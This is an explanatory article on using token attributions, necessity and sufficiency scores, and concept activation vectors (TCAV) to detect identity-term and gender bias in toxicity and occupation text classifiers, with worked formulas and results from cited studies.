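# Concept-based explanations for finding bias in text classifiers

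## What counts as a bias, a concept and an explanation in text classification?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as toxic or not toxic, to a piece of text. Online forums use classifiers to filter comments, and recruiters can use them to sort biographies and résumés. A concept-based explanation describes what the model relies on in terms of properties that people recognize in a text, such as negative sentiment, implicit abuse or an applicant's gender, instead of single words. People can use these explanations to find biases, which are cases where the predictions depend systematically on some property of the text.

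*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. This line of research defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, and neither sentence fits that definition. The sentences differ only in the identity term, a word that names a social group. The usual diagnosis is that words like "gay" appear relatively often in the training comments that human raters marked as toxic.

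The behaviour has persisted since that early example, which came from a small model. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five widely used commercial moderation services and found that they still rely heavily on identity terms. The services flag counter-speech and plain descriptions that contain words such as "Muslims", and they miss hateful messages that use coded language. Results on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of harmless examples of queer slang, give a rough idea of the size of the error. The hate-speech classifier HateBERT marked 31.16% of the examples as toxic, and a simpler classifier, part of the filter for the Dolma training corpus, marked 7.81%.

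### From tokens to a label

Garg and colleagues write the classifier as $f(x) = \sigma(g(x))$. The model first splits the text into tokens, $x = [x_1, \dots, x_n]$, each a word or a piece of a word. A neural network turns the tokens into a representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text. The last layer uses this representation to compute the logit $g(x)$, a raw score for the label, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which a text gets the label "toxic".

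A probability of 98% corresponds to a logit of about +3.9, and 2% to about −3.9, so swapping one word moved the logit by nearly 8. Some explanation methods use the logit because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. Raising the logit by one point from 3.9 increases the probability only from 98% to 99.3%, so a strong dependence can show up as only a small change in probability.

### Explaining one prediction by its words

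The simplest way to explain the 98% is to delete words one at a time and run the classifier again after each deletion. The drop in the score when "gay" is deleted is that word's influence on this prediction, and the same test can be repeated for "people" and every other word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) set out this procedure in a general form that covers words, phrases and the model's internal units. A token attribution is an explanation that gives each token a score for its influence on one prediction.

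Two refinements dominate the literature. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, with the most weight on versions close to the original text. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the words as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them as a fair payoff. (Deletion has an obvious weakness, which is that "Some people are" is not a sentence that anybody posts.)

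Attributions can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". This is a spurious correlation, a link between a property and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task.

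An attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading one as the other, since a feature that matters overall may not matter for a particular text, and vice versa. Most explanation methods for text are local, according to the review by Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*. Users therefore have to choose which texts to inspect, which is difficult if they don't yet know what the bias is.

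### Necessity and sufficiency

"Influence" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction changes if the word changes (necessity), or that the prediction stays the same as long as the word stays (sufficiency). *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women". For a good hate-speech detector, "women" should be fairly necessary for the label, because hate speech requires a target group and "I hate oranges" has none. The word should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless.

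Their definitions take a text $c$ from the neighbourhood of the original, a word $a$ at position $i$, an alternative $a'$, the predicted label $y$ and the other label $y'$:

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$S = P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

Necessity $N$ is the chance that replacing the word flips the prediction away from $y$. Sufficiency $S$ is the chance that inserting the word into a similar text that lacks it and has the other label flips the prediction to $y$. Both estimates use a language model trained on harmless text to rewrite parts of the sentence. The rewrites always replace the word for necessity and always keep it for sufficiency.

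In one classifier's prediction for the sentence "These women disgust me so much", the word "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.30, which is roughly what one would want. When "Muslims" replaced "women", both scores were 1. The same classifier flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims as hateful, compared with 2% of those about women. The high sufficiency score for "Muslims" was therefore a sign of this error on harmless sentences, even though it was calculated only on hateful ones.

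Those test sentences come from HateCheck, a challenge set, which is a small set of test texts written to expose particular weaknesses. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based *HateCheck* on earlier research and on interviews with staff of organisations that deal with online hate. It has 3,728 short cases in 29 functional tests, covering seven protected groups. Many cases come in contrasting pairs such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". On neutral statements like "We are a group of [IDENTITY]", two classifiers built on the language model BERT were right 20.6% and 58.7% of the time. Perspective, a toxicity service from Google's Jigsaw unit that much of this research has tested, was right 84.1% of the time. (Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service.) Another commercial product, SiftNinja, scored 100% on the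 neutral statements but caught only 7.9% of statements like "I hate [IDENTITY]", so a perfect result on one functional test can mean that the model hardly flags anything.

### What makes something a concept

Identity terms are easy to list and swap, but much of what people write about social groups contains none of the listed terms. When Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) built the test data for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, they asked human raters which groups a comment refers to, to catch phrases like "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". The raters were recognising a concept, a property of the text that is meaningful to people and that many wordings can share.

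Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, say that a concept is hard to define precisely and instead offer three criteria, which they do not claim are complete. Meaningfulness requires that an example of the concept means something by itself, and much the same thing to different people. Coherency requires that the examples resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept must be present for the class to be predicted correctly. They worked with images, where a patch of black and white stripes meets the first two criteria and a single pixel does not. In text, a set of short sentences with unflattering adjectives might meet those two criteria as examples of negative sentiment.

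The importance criterion fits less well. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) applied these criteria to toxicity classifiers and chose sentiment as their concept, while noting that negative sentiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for toxicity. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but harmless, while "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult built on a positive word. Sentiment is a helpful signal, which is a much weaker requirement than the one Ghorbani and colleagues set. Even this weaker requirement is too strong for finding bias, because the concepts of interest often should have no importance at all. A test of whether an applicant's gender matters to a screening model can't require in advance that it does. Ghorbani and colleagues found a mild case of a concept mattering more than it should when players' jerseys, not the ball, turned out to be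 the most important concept for recognising basketball pictures. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 had a jersey in them.

The concept a person defines can also differ from the feature a model has learned. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that their classifier gave "I saw these people." a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01. If the pattern holds over many adjectives, the classifier has learned something that behaves like negative sentiment. The feature might still be narrower, such as "unkind words about people", or broader. Nejadgholi and colleagues use *concept* for what the person specifies through examples and *feature* for what the classifier has learned, and they state that they assume the two match closely.

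Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey research that starts with a pattern inside the model, which somebody then has to describe. A single neuron often responds to inputs that seem unrelated, because models store many patterns as overlapping combinations of neurons. Methods that start with a human concept usually look for it across the whole representation, for instance as a direction called a concept activation vector. These methods can only test concepts that someone has thought of, and the model may be using others.

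### Bias, and whether it is unfair

Researchers can measure whether a classifier's scores depend on a property of the text, but deciding whether that dependence is unfair requires a judgment about what the classifier is for. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but not the second, so a difference in toxicity scores is defensible, and a rule that forced the scores to be equal could hurt the group it was meant to protect. Borkan and colleagues likewise note that not every difference between groups' score distributions is a harmful bias.

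Their dataset, Civil Comments, shows why the line is hard to draw from data alone. It holds 1.8 million comments posted on English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, all rated for toxicity by people and about 450,000 also labeled for the identities they mention (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality. A classifier that gives higher toxicity scores to comments containing the word "gay" has therefore learned a real pattern in the data. The pattern counts as spurious only because the task is to detect abuse, and being about gay people doesn't make a comment abusive. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues give the example of gender and occupation, which are correlated in the world itself. Collecting a better sample won't remove that correlation, so the designers have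 to decide that they don't want the model to reproduce it.

The same review distinguishes two notions of fairness, using the example of a system that sorts résumés. Outcome fairness concerns results across groups, such as whether the system accepts men and women at the same rate or makes errors about them equally often. Procedural fairness concerns how the system reaches its decisions, and would require the system to rely on skills and not on names, pronouns or anything else closely tied to gender. A system could satisfy either and fail the other. For example, one that adds points to every woman's score until the acceptance rates match has equal outcomes but an openly gendered procedure. Nejadgholi and colleagues add the requirement that a legitimate feature should carry similar weight for every group. Most fairness metrics measure outcomes, whereas explanations are mainly relevant to procedure.

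Checking the procedure has often meant checking whether the model uses gendered words, but De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) give good reason in *Bias in Bios* to doubt that this is enough. Their dataset, also called Bias in Bios, contains 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. The classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. For each occupation, they measured the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. Such gaps can compound an existing imbalance. Suppose that 20% of the people in an occupation are women, and that the classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. Women then make up about 16% of the people it recognises, so a recruiter who works from that list sees a smaller share of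 women than the occupation actually has.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from every biography and retrained the classifiers. The gaps shrank, but substantial gaps remained, and they still correlated with the existing share of women in each occupation. For the simplest classifier, which uses only the presence or absence of words, this correlation was 0.85 before the deletion and 0.74 after.

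## What do word-level explanations of bias miss?

De-Arteaga and colleagues retrained classifiers without names, pronouns and titles, but gaps between women and men remained. An auditor who looked only for such words would have wrongly judged these classifiers unbiased. In their 2022 review of explainability and fairness, Balkır and colleagues use concerns like this to make a general case for explanations above the level of single words.

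The reviewers first searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics, for papers that cite a well-known explanation method and contain "fair", "fairness" or "bias". Many of these papers mention social bias as a motivation, but only a handful used an explanation method to investigate it, mostly on a few examples for demonstration. One applied SHAP to two texts to illustrate the political bias of a hate-speech model. The reviewers added four studies from outside the search, including one of their own, for a total of seven. Five deal with hate speech or abusive language, one with sentiment and toxicity, and one with political bias in German news. The search missed work from other fields' conferences, but papers that mention fairness evidently cite explanation methods much more often than they use them to study it.

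### The case for more abstract explanations

Balkır and colleagues begin their argument by noting that local explanations leave the user to pick which texts to examine. Concepts partly solve this problem. Someone still has to propose a concept, such as "mentions of Muslims" or "negative sentiment", before a test can begin, but they only have to guess a kind of text rather than a specific example.

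Even if a developer happens to pick a comment that reveals bias, explaining that one prediction doesn't show how far the bias extends. If deleting "gay" lowers the comment's toxicity score, the developer still needs to know which other comments the model treats this way, because the repair depends on it. The review names concepts as one way to get findings that generalise. It also names Anchors, a method that searches a text for words that almost guarantee the prediction whatever surrounds them. The resulting rule applies to other texts too, so explanations made of words can also generalise.

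Some biases can't be traced to particular words. The review's example is differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise so that nobody can recover individual records from the model. The noise reduces accuracy, and does so more for groups with few examples in the training data. Token attributions would not reveal this disparity, and it is hard to see how a concept explanation would either. Comparing error rates across groups is a more direct way to find it.

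People may also fail to recognise a bias even when an explanation shows it. Suppose a hate-speech classifier wrongly flags posts in African American English mainly because they contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The explanation highlights the slur, and a reader who doesn't know about reclaimed slurs thinks the post was flagged for a good reason. A concept explanation that reported "slurs" would mislead this reader in the same way. Separate concepts for reclaimed and hostile uses would help, but whoever defined the concepts would already need to know the distinction.

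### Is a more abstract explanation more general?

The main argument for concept-based explanations is that they are more general, because a concept covers more wordings than a word does. This argument assumes that the model treats those wordings alike, and that has to be measured in the model itself.

An auditor might check a toxicity classifier for bias against non-religious people using a word list that contains "atheist" and "atheists". The comment "My neighbours are people who do not believe in any god" contains neither word, so the audit skips it, even if the classifier scores it as toxic. Attributions wouldn't help much, because the influence may be spread over "not", "believe" and "god", none of which names a group, and deleting "not" changes the comment to one about believers. If the auditor instead defines the concept with a few dozen differently worded sentences about non-religious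 people, the test covers this comment too.

A broad concept can mislead in the other direction, by hiding differences between the groups it covers. In a separate paper on necessity and sufficiency, Balkır and colleagues ran six BERT classifiers on HateCheck's neutral and positive sentences about women and Muslims. Two of the six had been trained to detect abuse on different datasets, Founta and Davidson. If an auditor treats all the sentences as examples of one concept, "mentions a social group", the Founta classifier wrongly flags 40% of them and the Davidson classifier about 27%. Split by group, the Founta classifier flags 2% of the sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flags 31% and 22%. Nearly all of the Founta classifier's errors occur with the word "Muslims", whose sufficiency averages 0.82, against 0.34 for "women". A repair aimed at the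 broad concept, such as adding friendly sentences about both groups to the training data, would direct half its effort at a word that causes almost none of that classifier's errors. It makes sense to measure both the concept and the words under it, and to distrust the concept's figure when the figures for the words differ widely.

### Making word scores global

An auditor can also make word-level explanations global, by explaining every text in a large collection and combining the scores for each word. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, did this with Anchors. In their set-up, a language model randomly replaces other words in a text, and a word counts as an anchor if the prediction stays the same with high probability as long as that word stays in place. Take all the texts to which the classifier gives label $c$. Let $A^+(w,c)$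 be the number of times that word $w$ occurs in them as an anchor, and $A^-(w,c)$ the number of times that it occurs without being one. Two earlier ways to combine the scores are

$$G_{\text{sum}} = \sqrt{A^+(w,c)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{avg}} = \frac{A^+(w,c)}{A^+(w,c)+A^-(w,c)}$$

Sum-based and average scores can both rank the wrong words first, as some invented counts show. Suppose "the" is an anchor by chance in 400 of its 20,000 occurrences, "Christmas" in 90 of 100, and a misspelling in its only one. The sum-based scores, which are the square roots of the anchor counts, are 20, 9.5 and 1, so "the" ranks first. The averages are 0.02, 0.9 and 1, so the misspelling ranks first. The score that Mor and colleagues propose compares a word's share of all anchor occurrences with its share of all other occurrences, which lowers the ranking of both "the" and the misspelling. In an actual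 spam detector for Amazon reviews of toys and games, "Christmas" was among the ten words that most strongly pushed a review towards "spam".

The computation is slow. The public Anchors code took almost two days to process 10,000 documents, and still took more than an hour after optimisation. Mor and colleagues devised shortcuts that made the computation up to 30 times faster with a very mild loss of quality.

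With a ranking like this, the user doesn't have to pick texts, but any faults in the underlying scores affect the ranking. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared six attribution methods on two BERT-based classifiers. Attribution methods tend to give different scores for the same text and model, and they can systematically give higher scores to certain tokens, such as commas and full stops, or to certain positions in the text. Averaging over a large collection removes random noise but not these systematic differences.

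Sufficiency and necessity scores are more helpful because they address more exact questions. On hateful sentences, the Founta and Davidson classifiers gave "Muslims" nearly the same average SHAP score, 0.39 and 0.37, although their error rates on harmless sentences about Muslims were 78% and 22%. Their sufficiency scores were further apart, at 0.82 and 0.41. LIME did worse than SHAP, and its average score was slightly below zero for another classifier with a 78% error rate. Necessity predicted a different error, which was flagging harsh remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Founta classifier, which had the lowest necessity for both group words, flagged 37% of these remarks, while the classifier with the highest necessity flagged none.

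Token scores from one set of sentences can therefore predict errors on another set, and people who argue for concept-based explanations tend to overlook this generality. But the evidence covers only six classifiers and two groups, and Balkır and colleagues knew before they began that identity terms were likely to cause problems.

### Do explanations help make classifiers fairer?

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran a much broader test of token attributions. They took comments about race, gender and religion from Civil Comments and from Jigsaw, another toxicity dataset, and left out those with slurs. They then applied 16 variants of attribution methods to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and to three small language models that answered a yes-or-no question about toxicity. For each comment $x$ they measured individual unfairness:

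$$IU(x) = \Big|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g' \in G'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \Big|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label the model predicted for $x$, $G'$ is the set of other groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment with its group words swapped for those of group $g'$. If attributions reveal bias, comments with high unfairness should also have high attributions on the group word.

For race, deleting the group word worked best on BERT, with a correlation of up to 0.66. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the best methods reached only 0.32. A common version of SHAP reached 0.21 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3-4B. In a small study, six annotators rated bias with the help of attributions, and their ratings reached a correlation of at most 0.43. Wang and colleagues conclude that the better methods can detect biased predictions. However, this is an easy test, because deleting a group word and swapping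 it are nearly the same experiment. Anyone who has the word list can also do the swap directly.

The results on choosing the fairest of several models support the same conclusion. Swapping words in a validation set predicted which models would be fairest on new comments, and it ranked the language models in exactly the right order. No attribution method matched it consistently, and many required more computation. None of the attribution measures predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance, but neither did measuring those gaps on the validation set.

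Wang and colleagues also tried a deliberately incomplete word list, with a handful of pronouns in place of 222 words per gender, and the results were almost as good. This is a good but partial answer to the objection that nobody can list every relevant word, because the measure of unfairness still relied on the 222 words. Neither the explanation nor that measure covered comments that reveal gender in other ways.

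Attributions helped more when used during training. Wang and colleagues added a training penalty that grows with the attribution on group words. Across models, this narrowed the gaps between groups in false negative rate (the share of toxic comments that a classifier misses). With one gradient-based method on BERT, the gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. However, the gap in accuracy between the same groups grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version tuned to keep it small.

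In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) tested whether fairer models give better explanations, and whether models that give better explanations are fairer. They used 10,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, covering five medical occupations, and 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the classifier predicts which article of the human rights convention a state violated. They defined fairness as equal performance for women and men in the biographies, and for cases against Eastern European and other states in the court data. They judged explanations by how well the highlighted passages matched reference annotations and whether those passages were enough to reproduce the prediction. They trained RoBERTa classifiers with five methods meant to improve fairness and three meant to improve explanations.

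Fairness and agreement with human highlights did not improve together. On the biographies, penalizing overconfident predictions cut the gap between women and men from 2.0 to 1.0 points, but agreement fell from 52.0% to 49.4%. On the court cases, a model that selects its evidence first and predicts from that alone raised agreement from 48.8% to 57.1%, while the gap grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Brandl and colleagues call fairness and explainability "orthogonal", but with eight methods and differences this small, it would be safer to say "no visible relation".

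Word-level explanations can still expose a bias in some cases. In an artificial version of the biographies, every nurse in the training data was a woman and every surgeon was a man. Attributions for this version gave high scores to words like "she" and "he" for every model whose input included them.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, found a similar separation between explanations and fairness on 11,000 cases from the same court. They trained a legal version of BERT to push apart its representations of opposites related to warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people stereotype groups. The gap in positive predictions between cases that mention an ethnic minority and the rest barely changed, from 0.119 to 0.117. But SHAP explanations became less faithful in all five training runs,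 meaning that the top-ranked words alone reproduced the prediction less well. Randomly paired words had the same effect. The change in explanations therefore did not indicate a change in fairness, and El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that fairness must be measured separately.

### Real correlations and the limits of ignoring identity

The link between gender and occupation exists outside the training data, as Balkır and colleagues note in their review, but methods for removing spurious correlations often assume that a correlation is an accident of the training data and will break when the data change. The biographies that Brandl and colleagues used show how much a classifier gains from this link. The training set has 1,638 nurses, of whom 1,486 are women, and 1,280 surgeons, of whom 190 are women. The odds that a biography describes a nurse rather than a surgeon are therefore 1.3 to 1 before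 the classifier reads any of the text. The word "she" raises them to 7.8 to 1, and "he" changes them to 7.2 to 1 in favour of surgeon. A classifier that uses pronouns will be more accurate on this sample and on any other that reflects the professions as they are, so a method that removes only correlations that don't hold in new data would leave this one in place. An explanation can show that "she" counted towards "nurse", but it doesn't reveal a mistake if the classifier is judged by accuracy.

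The usual check is whether a model ignores words explicitly linked to a protected attribute. Balkır and colleagues compare this to "fairness through unawareness", the view that an algorithm is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes (*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, 2023). The standard objection is that other information reveals the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) mentions height and zip code, and adds that even reasonable predictors such as study time or earlier health care can depend on the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes modeling how social biases affect people and compensating for those biases, which requires information about the attribute.

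Brandl and colleagues tried a method close to enforced unawareness, replacing names, pronouns and titles in the biographies with neutral ones. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict gender from the model's representations. Its accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 93.2% for the ordinary model. Although gender was much harder to predict from the representations, the performance gap between women and men grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. On the artificial data, where all nurses were women, the same method scored 61.5 out of 100 on male nurses, while the other methods in that comparison scored 0. Hiding gender words can evidently help a model that relies on little else, but it doesn't guarantee equal results on ordinary data.

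A test for the concept of gender can catch proxies that a list of pronouns misses. But if passing the test means that the model ignores gender, the ideal is still a model that is unaware of group differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this is often the wrong ideal. For example, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, so a model that judges harm should distinguish between them. They tested ten language models on 16,000 questions, and their results indicate that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire when group differences matter. Hate-speech detection depends on such differences, since a classifier that ignored identity could not tell "I hate women" from "I hate oranges".

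## How is a classifier's sensitivity to a concept measured?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which an auditor can use to measure whether a toxicity classifier relies on a concept defined by example sentences instead of a word list. The auditor uses the sentences to find a direction in the classifier's representation space, then checks whether moving the representations of other texts in this direction raises their score for "toxic". TCAV was first applied to image classifiers, with "stripes" as a concept for the class "zebra", but every step also works for text.

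### From example sentences to a score

To test for bias against non-religious people, the auditor collects perhaps 50 sentences about them and a larger set of random comments. The auditor runs the classifier on all of these texts and records the representation $r(x)$ of each text $x$ at one layer. In classifiers built on RoBERTa, this is usually the vector for a special token at the start of the text, because the final layers compute the logit from that vector. Let $h$ be those final layers, so the logit of $x$ is $h(r(x))$.

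Next, the auditor trains a simple linear classifier to separate the representations of the concept sentences from those of the random comments. Its decision boundary is a flat surface in the representation space. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this surface and points to the side of the concept sentences. If the separator can't tell the two sets apart on new texts, the vector doesn't stand for the concept. If it can, the representation contains the concept, but the model may still not use it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat these as two separate questions and leave the second to the directional derivative:

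$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(r(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h(r(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(r(x)) \cdot v_C$$

This is the rate at which the logit changes as the representation of $x$ moves along the vector. For example, if the derivative is 0.3, a step of length 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.03. The TCAV score is the share of texts in a set $X$ with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

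A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every text towards the label, and a score near 0 means that it pushes almost every text away. A score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues took $X$ from the class under study, such as pictures of zebras. The studies of abuse detectors below used random tweets instead, to test whether adding a little of the concept would push ordinary text towards "abusive".

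Any two sets of texts produce a vector, even if the "concept" sentences have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. A score can pass this test by differing consistently from 0.5, even if the difference is small. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of 0.55 over 500 runs passes, although it suggests a very weak tendency.

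Using more random examples makes the concept activation vector (CAV) more stable, but it does not always make the score more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. But the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, and a derivative close to zero can change sign after a small change in the vector. Scores are therefore least reliable for concepts with little or no influence.

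Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in an experiment where the right answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and a different share of the captions was wrong in each training set. They then removed the captions from the test pictures to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people also looked at maps of the most influential pixels for the same networks. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

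### Direction and strength

The TCAV score does not tell a concept that barely moves the logit from one that dominates it. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, therefore added a magnitude score to the original one, which they call the direction score:

$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X,\ S_C(x) > 0} S_C(x)$$

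Suppose one classifier has derivatives of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 on four texts, and another has 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.9. Both have a direction score of 0.75, but their magnitude scores are 0.15 and 0.015. The size of the second classifier's negative derivative affects neither score, so it makes sense to look at the full distribution of derivatives as well.

The magnitude score was meant to find classifiers that treat a concept as enough for the label "abusive", whatever the context. Two of the three classifiers in the study had a direction score of 1 for negative descriptions of protected groups, with magnitudes of 0.04 and 0.15. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against using these numbers as absolute scores. One reason for caution is that doubling every logit of a classifier doubles the magnitude score without changing how the classifier ranks any two texts. Comparing the score with those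 of random concepts in the same classifier partly corrects for this.

Schnoor and colleagues also use the size of the derivative, but to express how certain its sign is. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_C(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of the derivative due to sampling the examples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\tau$ is 0.05, a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.58 and one of 0.15 contributes 0.999, whereas the original score counts both as 1. Under this statistical model, each contribution is the probability that the concept truly raises the logit for that text. Because $\tau$ shrinks as the auditor adds examples, even a tiny effect eventually scores close to 1, so the graded score can't replace a measure of the effect's strength.

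### What the final layers do to the score

If the layers after the chosen representation are linear, the derivative is the same for every text. Write the logit as $h(r) = w \cdot r + b$, with a fixed weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$. Then

$$\nabla h(r) = w \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_C(x) = w \cdot v_C \ \text{ for every } x$$

With a linear final layer, the derivative doesn't depend on the text, so it is positive for every text or for none, and each vector scores exactly 1 or 0. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, state this as a theorem and use it to save computation, since a single product replaces a pass through the network for every text. An average of 0.7 over repeated runs therefore means that 70% of the resampled vectors point in a direction that raises the logit for every text, not that 70% of texts respond to the concept.

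RoBERTa's standard classification head is not linear. It multiplies the representation by a matrix $A$, adds a constant vector $a$, applies the function tanh to each resulting number, and only then computes a weighted sum. With $u(x) = A\,r(x) + a$, the derivative becomes

$$S_C(x) = \sum_j w_j\,(A v_C)_j\,\big(1 - \tanh^2 u_j(x)\big)$$

The last factor is the only one that depends on the text, and it lies between 0 and 1. The text can therefore shrink the contribution of a hidden unit $j$ but never reverse its sign. For example, if two units have contributions of +1 and −2 before shrinking, a text with $u = (0, 2)$ gives factors of 1 and 0.07, so the derivative is +0.86. For a text with $u = (2, 0)$, it is −1.93. A vector can score strictly between 0 and 1 only if some units have positive contributions and others negative, and the sign of their sum varies between texts. If all the contributions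 have the same sign, the score is 0 or 1, as in the linear case.

This may be why the choice of texts in $X$ made little difference (much less than the choice of vector) when Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) applied TCAV to RoBERTa classifiers in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*.

### Averaged vectors and trained separators

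The same study first tried trained separators, as in the original method, but the results depended so heavily on the random texts that they were not reproducible. Nejadgholi and colleagues switched to a simpler vector, the average of a few concept representations:

$$v_C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_j)$$

For each concept, they chose 100 tweets by hand and made 1,000 vectors, each from five randomly chosen tweets. Their sentiment study from the same year also used averages, with 50 sentences per vector.

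Aslam and colleagues suggest that the instability comes from their use of support vector machines. These separate two groups of examples with a boundary that depends mainly on the few examples closest to it, so a new random sample can change the boundary's direction considerably. An average gives every example equal weight. But the 2022 formula includes no random texts, so it doesn't measure how concept texts differ from other texts.

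A small case with two-dimensional representations makes the difference clear. Let the gradient of the logit be $(1, -1)$, the mean of the concept texts $(2, 3)$ and the mean of the random texts $(0, 3)$. Concept texts differ from random ones only in the first number, and raising that number raises the logit. The averaged vector nevertheless gives a negative derivative, while the difference between the means gives a positive one:

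$$(1,-1)\cdot(2,3) = -1 \qquad\qquad (1,-1)\cdot\big[(2,3)-(0,3)\big] = +2$$

The gap of 3 comes from the random mean, since $(1,-1)\cdot(0,3) = -3$. In general, the derivative along the averaged vector equals the derivative along the difference of means plus the derivative along whatever all the texts share. With a linear layer, the same classifier and concept would get a score of 0 using the averaged vector and 1 using the difference of means.

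The same arithmetic could explain why results for random concepts differ between papers. In both 2022 papers, concepts made of unrelated tweets scored 0.00 on average for every classifier and label, with almost no variation. In the 2023 paper, which went back to trained separators, random concepts scored 0.5 for one classifier and 0.7 for the other two, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Nejadgholi and colleagues expected the zeros because unrelated tweets don't form a coherent concept. But incoherence alone should produce an arbitrary direction, and Wenkmann and Garreau give 0.5 as the expected score for a random direction.

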